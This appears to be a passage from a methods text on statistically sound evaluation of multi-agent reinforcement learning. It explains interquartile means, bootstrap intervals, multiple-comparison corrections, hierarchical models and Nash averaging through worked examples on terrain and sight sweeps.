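A confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. But more runs don't reduce the spread, which is how much one run may differ from another. Tanaka and Mahmood measure spread by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the possible range of scores.

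The shaded bands in *TABX*'s graphs show one standard error on each side of the average over five seeds. If the scores are normally distributed, such a band contains the true average only about 63 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent interval would be about 2.8 times as wide. Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of the papers in their survey gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

### Interquartile means, bootstraps and a standard protocol

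The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 0, 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, the ordinary mean is 0.69 and the IQM, the average of the middle four, is 0.90. The IQM is less sensitive to a few extreme runs, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) shows that it needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision. But it can leave out complete failure in a quarter of the runs, as it does here.

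If a quarter of the configurations in a sweep have narrow sight and an algorithm does worst there, an interquartile mean (IQM) over the whole grid can discard the results that the study was meant to examine.

A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of such a summary. With ten runs on each of six scenarios, it works as follows:

1. For each scenario separately, draw ten scores at random from its ten runs. The same run may appear more than once.
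2. Calculate the IQM of the 60 scores drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results as a 95 per cent interval.

Every repeat uses the same scenarios, so the interval shows how results might vary with new seeds but not with different scenarios. It therefore cannot rule out a change of ranking like the one on six SMAC maps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also warns that the intervals are too narrow with only three runs per task.

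The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of algorithm A scores higher than a random run of algorithm B on the same scenario, averaged over scenarios. It does not measure the size of the difference. If every run of A wins 71 per cent of its battles and every run of B wins 70 per cent, the probability of improvement is 1.

Gorsane and colleagues combine these tools in a standard protocol. Researchers tune all the algorithms with the same computing budget and train each one ten times per task. Tests during training follow SMAC's usual schedule. At the end, the best policy found plays 320 more episodes, because a policy chosen for its score in 32 episodes may have scored well by luck. Researchers then report the results for every task, the IQM with a bootstrap interval, the probability of improvement and the full distribution of scores, and publish the raw data.

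This protocol rescales the returns on each task so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a step that is unsuitable for measuring an interaction. Suppose all of A's runs score 10.2 and all of B's score 10.0 at one sight angle, and they score 15 and 10 at another. A's rescaled lead is 1 at both angles, although its original lead is 25 times larger at the second. A study of how the lead changes should therefore compare win rates or log-odds before any such rescaling.

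### False alarms in 486 comparisons

Four algorithms form six pairs, so comparing every pair on 81 configurations takes 486 tests. If no two algorithms differ anywhere and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the researcher can expect about 24 false alarms. Each would look like a condition that favours one algorithm, and it is usually easy to think of a reason afterwards.

The simplest remedy is to declare one main hypothesis in advance, so that the sweep needs only one main test. The researcher can present any other patterns as ideas for later experiments.

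If every comparison matters, the researcher can correct for the number of comparisons, though the protocol of Gorsane and colleagues doesn't include a correction. The strictest common one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, here 486, which gives about 0.0001. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent but requires more runs. With five runs per algorithm, a standard two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008, even if every run of A beats every run of B. A result can pass the corrected threshold only with at least nine runs per algorithm.

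The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. When its assumptions hold, it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant, here to 5%. The researcher sorts the 486 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position × 0.05/486, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. If the 100th p-value is 0.010, it passes, because its threshold is 0.0103. The correction suits a broad search for promising conditions better than a single important claim.

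Neither correction prevents another common mistake, which is to conclude that a setting changes an algorithm's lead because the lead is statistically significant at one value of the setting and not at another. Suppose A leads by 0.12 with narrow sight and by 0.08 with wide sight, each with a standard error of 0.05. Only the first lead is significant, but the difference between them is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.07, so there is no good evidence that sight changes the lead. The researcher has to test the difference between the two leads.

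A third approach is to fit one model to the whole sweep. For example:

D(θ) = b₀ + b₁ × narrow + b₂ × bushes + b₃ × narrow × bushes + u(θ).

The variables "narrow" and "bushes" are 1 when the condition is present and 0 otherwise, and u(θ) is whatever is specific to one configuration. The coefficient b₃ is how much more narrow sight changes A's lead when there are bushes than when there are none. Every configuration helps to estimate b₃, so this one estimate replaces dozens of separate tests.

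Such a model can also moderate extreme results by partial pooling, which pulls each estimate toward the average for similar configurations. Suppose A leads by 0.30 at one configuration, with a standard error of 0.10. At similar configurations the average lead is 0.10, and the true leads vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model gives the measured lead a weight of 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2, so its estimate is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14.

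The model assumes that similar configurations have similar leads. That would be wrong for the single-agent memory test described earlier, where the model would smooth out A2C's sharp drop beyond a length of 30. The researcher should therefore plot the raw results next to the model's estimates.

### The mix of scenarios behind an average

An average over a sweep depends on how many configurations of each kind the grid contains. Suppose a new method gains 0.10 over an old one in open terrain and loses 0.20 among bushes. On a grid of eight open scenarios and two with bushes, its average gain is

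(8 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.20)/10 = +0.04.

On a grid with five scenarios of each kind, the new method's average advantage is −0.05. Both averages are correct. The new method comes out ahead whenever fewer than a third of the scenarios have bushes, so the mix of scenarios in the grid determines which method wins.

Castro wants researchers to rely less on averages and analyse each game separately. He argues that the best hyperparameters and the right length of training differ between games, and that anyone who looks only at the overall score is "failing to see the trees for the forest". He is clearly right in the case of a study of how terrain affects algorithms, because averaging across terrains removes the effect being studied.

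The argument for averaging across tasks is mainly that it reduces noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues that with few runs per task, a bootstrap interval for a single task is not very useful, but combining runs from many tasks gives a more reliable one. Analysing tasks separately also brings back the problem of multiple tests. If two algorithms never differed, comparing them on 60 games at the 5% level would produce about three false positives. Castro also co-wrote the *Statistical Precipice* paper, and his comparison of DQN and Rainbow uses the IQM with bootstrap intervals.

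A sweep can combine both approaches. To study bushes, the researcher can average over enemy strengths and team sizes but report open and bushy terrain separately. This gives each terrain enough runs without hiding the difference between them. The averages are only safe if bushes have a similar effect at every enemy strength, which the researcher can check with the model above. If an overall score is necessary, it should weight each kind of terrain by how often users expect to meet it.

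### Scenarios that repeat one another

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging for cases where nobody knows the right task weights and a benchmark may contain many near-copies of the same task. It treats evaluation as a game between two players. One picks an algorithm to get a high score, and the other picks a task to keep the score low. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Each algorithm's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks.

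These invented win rates match the earlier gains and losses:

| | Open terrain | Bushes |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Old method | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The second player always picks bushes, because the old method is the best reply to bushes and does worse there than in the open. The ratings are therefore 0.40 for the new method and 0.60 for the old one. Adding seven more copies of the open scenario would raise the new method's ordinary average but would not change these ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that researchers can therefore include every available task without letting easy or repeated ones bias the result. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also argues for ratings that ignore copies, because they remove the need to select tasks by hand.

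The example also shows the main drawback of Nash averaging, since the open terrain has no influence on the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on a few tasks even when there is plenty of other data. Nash averaging also cannot give important tasks more weight. If only one battle in ten takes place among bushes, the new method wins a larger share of battles overall (0.76 against 0.69), yet Nash averaging still ranks it last.

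Nash averaging is more useful for a benchmark that has grown from many sources than for a planned sweep. In a sweep, the researcher knows which configurations share a terrain and can set each terrain's weight directly.
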